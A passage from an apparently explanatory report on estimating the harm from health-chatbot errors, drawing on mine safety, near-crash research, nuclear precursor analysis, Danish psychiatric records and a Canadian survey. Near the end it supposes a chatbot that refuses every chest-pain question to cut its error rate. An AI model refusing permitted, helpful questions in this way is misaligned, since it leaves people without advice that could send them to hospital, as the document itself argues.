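| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 36,000 | 4,000 | 4.0% | 120 |
| After halving the minor errors | 18,000 | 4,000 | 2.2% | 114 |
| After halving the drug errors | 36,000 | 2,000 | 3.8% | 66 |

A manager who assumed a fixed ratio of three harms per 1,000 errors would predict 66 people harmed after the first improvement and 114 after the second, and would therefore rank the two improvements in the wrong order.

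Researchers have tested the triangle on American mines. One of them explains in ISHN's *The safety triangle* that the result depended on how they graded injuries. When they used the number of working days lost, the less severe the injuries were, the weaker their link with later deaths, as the triangle predicts. When they used the mine safety agency's standard categories, they did not find that pattern. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there the following year, with significant caveats. Counting these incidents could help an inspector decide which mine to visit, because a badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind. But preventing minor injuries, for example by issuing better gloves, wouldn't necessarily prevent deaths from roof falls.

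### Near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes

Road safety researchers have a similar problem, because even a large study of everyday driving records few crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, examined whether near-crashes could make up for this shortage, using data from 100 cars fitted with sensors and video cameras. A crash was any contact with an object that transferred measurable energy, and a near-crash was an event in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. Their main comparison covered 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes.

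Crashes and near-crashes had similar numbers of contributing factors, such as a drowsy driver or an icy road, with averages of 2.04 and 2.14. For each additional near-crash a driver had, the expected number of crashes rose by 23%. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic conditions, road layout and surface condition. It did not vary detectably with the driver's age or sex, the lighting or the weather.

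When the ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies, combining the two distorts the estimated risk. Suppose there are normally ten near-crashes for every crash, and a slippery road triples crashes but only doubles near-crashes. The combined count rises from 11 to 23, so the road appears to roughly double the risk. Guo and colleagues found that the combined data understated the risk for every factor they assessed, but gave narrower confidence intervals. They therefore recommend using near-crashes to identify serious dangers in small studies, and treat the estimated risk as a minimum.

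Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in five of the 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive manoeuvre. Near misses with AI advice have the same limitation, since somebody has to notice the error.

Other researchers estimate the ratio from the circumstances of each event. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* does this with a statistical model whose predictions matched observed crashes reasonably well, although it was based on only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. The usefulness of near-crashes also depends on severity. For the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), researchers graded 2,000 near-crashes by hand and concluded that near-crashes are useful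 for studying events of moderate and high severity, but that their value for studying extreme crashes needs more research.

### Giving each event its own probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has almost no reactor accidents to count, so it estimates how close each reported event came to causing one. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If a plant loses its outside power supply, for example, analysts use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core, given that event and any equipment that failed. If a safety system is merely out of order, they calculate how much this raises the probability of core damage while it lasts. An event generally counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least one in a million, and as an "important" precursor if it is at least one in 10,000.

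Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes how this works in practice. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and nine of the events were precursors. One event that did not qualify occurred at the Watts Bar plant, where an operator mistakenly closed a valve and disabled a cooling system while its twin was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the risk fell below the threshold. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant did count as a precursor, with a four in a million chance of core damage.

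Between 2015 and 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. If plants had prevented half of the 72, they would have nearly halved the number of precursors but removed less than a fifth of the risk.

A deployer can weigh its audited errors in the same way. Suppose experts find 80 errors in 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and estimate how likely each is to harm someone, allowing for the chance that the user ignores the advice or someone catches the error.

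| Kind of error | Errors found | Chance that each one does harm | Expected harms per million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 |
| Moderate | 28 | 1 in 1,000 | 14 |
| Grave | 2 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

The total is 119 harms, and two of the 80 errors account for 84% of it. The error rate of 4% is accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points, but the estimate of harm is much rougher because it depends mostly on those two errors. Chance variation alone gives the last row a 95% interval of about 12 to 361 harms. Sampling the riskiest topics more heavily would narrow that interval.

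The probabilities in the table are also only expert judgments. Nuclear analysts can use long records of how often pumps and generators fail, but a deployer has nothing comparable until it finds out what its users did with the advice.

### What the Danish records leave out

Some researchers work in the other direction, starting with people who came to harm and checking whether a chatbot was involved. The Danish study that Reiter described searched nearly 11 million psychiatric notes on 53,974 patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. It found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 of the patients showed potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. The most common consequence was worse or more fixed delusions, according to *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*.

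The 38 cases among 53,974 patients amount to one in 1,420, but the risk per chatbot user can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of these patients used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for mental health, and notes that there are hardly any figures for patients. If a quarter of the Danish patients used chatbots, the 38 cases would amount to one user in 355, and if half did, one in 710.

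The number of cases is uncertain too, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Notes about potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes this partly to greater awareness among staff.

The notes don't include the conversations, so they can't show whether the chatbot gave bad advice. The researchers' criteria for potential harm included asking about suicide methods and using a chatbot to focus excessively on calories during an eating disorder. In the second case, the chatbot's calorie figures may have been correct. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it.

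Establishing what would have happened without the chatbot is even harder. Suppose 1,000 patients use one and 50 of them get worse. If 45 out of 1,000 similar patients get worse without using one, the chatbot accounts for only five of the 50 cases. This comparison also requires the two groups to be equally ill at the start. Someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night writing to a chatbot, in which case the illness caused the heavy use.

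*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several factors in the psychosis and not the main cause. It suggests that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what purpose. If clinicians asked every patient, including those who were doing well, researchers could calculate how common harm is among users.

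### The fivefold figure from Canada

The Canadian Medical Association commissioned an online survey of about 5,000 people in November 2025. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reports that people who followed health advice from AI were five times more likely to experience harm than those who did not. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* more carefully reports that they were five times more likely to *say* they had suffered an adverse reaction or a negative effect on their health.

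Neither article gives the two percentages behind the ratio, which could be 5% and 1% or 50% and 10%. The Laker reports that in the previous year's survey, 23% of respondents had experienced an adverse reaction or negative health effect from following online advice, whether or not it came from AI. If that share had stayed the same and half of all respondents had followed AI advice, a fivefold ratio would mean that about 38% of those who followed it and 8% of everyone else had experienced such effects. Few of those effects could have been serious, because otherwise doctors would be treating millions of Canadians for them.

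The question's wording may also have inflated the ratio. If the new survey again asked about harm from following online advice, people who had followed none could hardly say yes, regardless of the quality of the AI's advice.

People who follow AI advice may also be sicker to begin with. Srivastava and Sah describe a way to check how much a hidden difference of this kind could explain, called the *E-value*. For a risk ratio RR, it is

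E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of five, this gives about 9.5, so illness could explain the whole ratio if it were about 9.5 times as common among people who followed AI advice and made people about 9.5 times as likely to report harm. That seems unlikely, but weaker links could explain much of the ratio. If both factors were three instead of 9.5, illness could account for a ratio of up to 1.8, reducing the observed ratio from five to about 2.8. This calculation does not account for errors caused by a badly worded question.

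Even an accurate ratio would not give the probability that an error causes harm, because the survey compared people who followed AI advice with people who didn't, and much of that advice was probably sound.

### Following up users after an audit

A deployer has the conversations, so it can send follow-up questions to the users whose conversations the experts audited. It can then compare users who received a wrong answer with those who received a sound answer to a similar question.

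Everyone in this comparison asked the chatbot for advice, so it doesn't matter that sicker people ask more often. But sicker people may also ask harder questions and therefore get more wrong answers, so the deployer has to match users on how complicated their cases are. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so among people with nearly identical questions, who gets the wrong answer is partly random, much as in a randomised trial.

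In the invented system, replies from 400 users who received a wrong answer would show that about 15% of errors take effect, give or take 3.5 percentage points. But only about one of the 400 would have been harmed, too few to estimate how often an uncaught error does harm. To observe 30 harms, the deployer would need replies from 10,000 users who had received a wrong answer. At a 4% error rate, that means auditing 250,000 conversations even if everybody replied.

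A more practical approach is to measure how many errors take effect and estimate the chance of harm from other evidence. Poison centres may already know how often a given overdose injures a child, and the tax authority publishes its penalties for late payment. The deployer should calculate expected harm separately for each kind of error, because people may be more willing to follow a wrong answer about vitamins than one about chemotherapy.

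### What consent and privacy allow

Medical records could reveal harm that users never connected with the advice, but many people would hesitate to share them. KFF found that 77% of the American public worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, but 41% of those who had used AI for their health had uploaded such information. Someone who uploads a blood test to have it explained has not agreed to the company linking months of conversations to a hospital file. A deployer should therefore ask separately for permission to review conversations, contact the user and obtain medical records. Users should be able to refuse any of these without losing the service.

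The Danish researchers did not need each patient's consent because the regional authority's legal office had waived that requirement under Danish health law. A chatbot company can't assume it would get the same access. A hospital or university could instead hold the linked data and give the company only totals. Small totals can still identify people, so the Danish researchers did not publish exact numbers for any type of harm with fewer than five patients.

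Asking for consent also changes who is in the study. *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Guo, 2010) describes the same problem in driving research. Recordings from volunteers' cars capture every safety event, but only for people who agreed to take part, while police records cover all drivers but only a small proportion of accidents. A deployer that is allowed to audit everyone's conversations can at least compare users who agree with users who refuse, just as it can compare people who reply with people who don't.

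### Harm that good advice prevents

Srivastava and Sah's formula assigns zero loss to a decision that does no harm, so it leaves out the benefits of good advice. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance may save a life. If one in 8,000 of the invented system's 960,000 sound answers prevented an injury, the system would prevent 120 injuries, as many as it caused.

Evidence of such benefits has the same gaps as evidence of harm. In the Danish notes, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or relieve loneliness. Subtracting these from the 38 potentially harmful cases would be a mistake, because psychiatric staff have more reason to write down a worrying conversation than a helpful one. Østergaard wants controlled trials of chatbot therapy as rigorous as those for other treatments.

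The benefit depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Someone who would have had no advice may gain much more from a correct answer than someone who would have seen a doctor. In KFF's poll, about one in five people who had used AI for health advice said that difficulty affording care was a major reason, rising to 32% of those with incomes below $40,000.

A deployer that measures harms but not benefits may make its service more dangerous. If its chatbot refused every question about chest pain, its error rate might fall, but it would no longer tell anyone to go to hospital. The deployer should therefore also follow up with users who received sound answers and ask what they would have done without them. It should report injuries prevented and injuries caused separately, because a net figure of zero could describe a chatbot that neither causes nor prevents injuries, or one that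 injures 120 people and protects 120 others.
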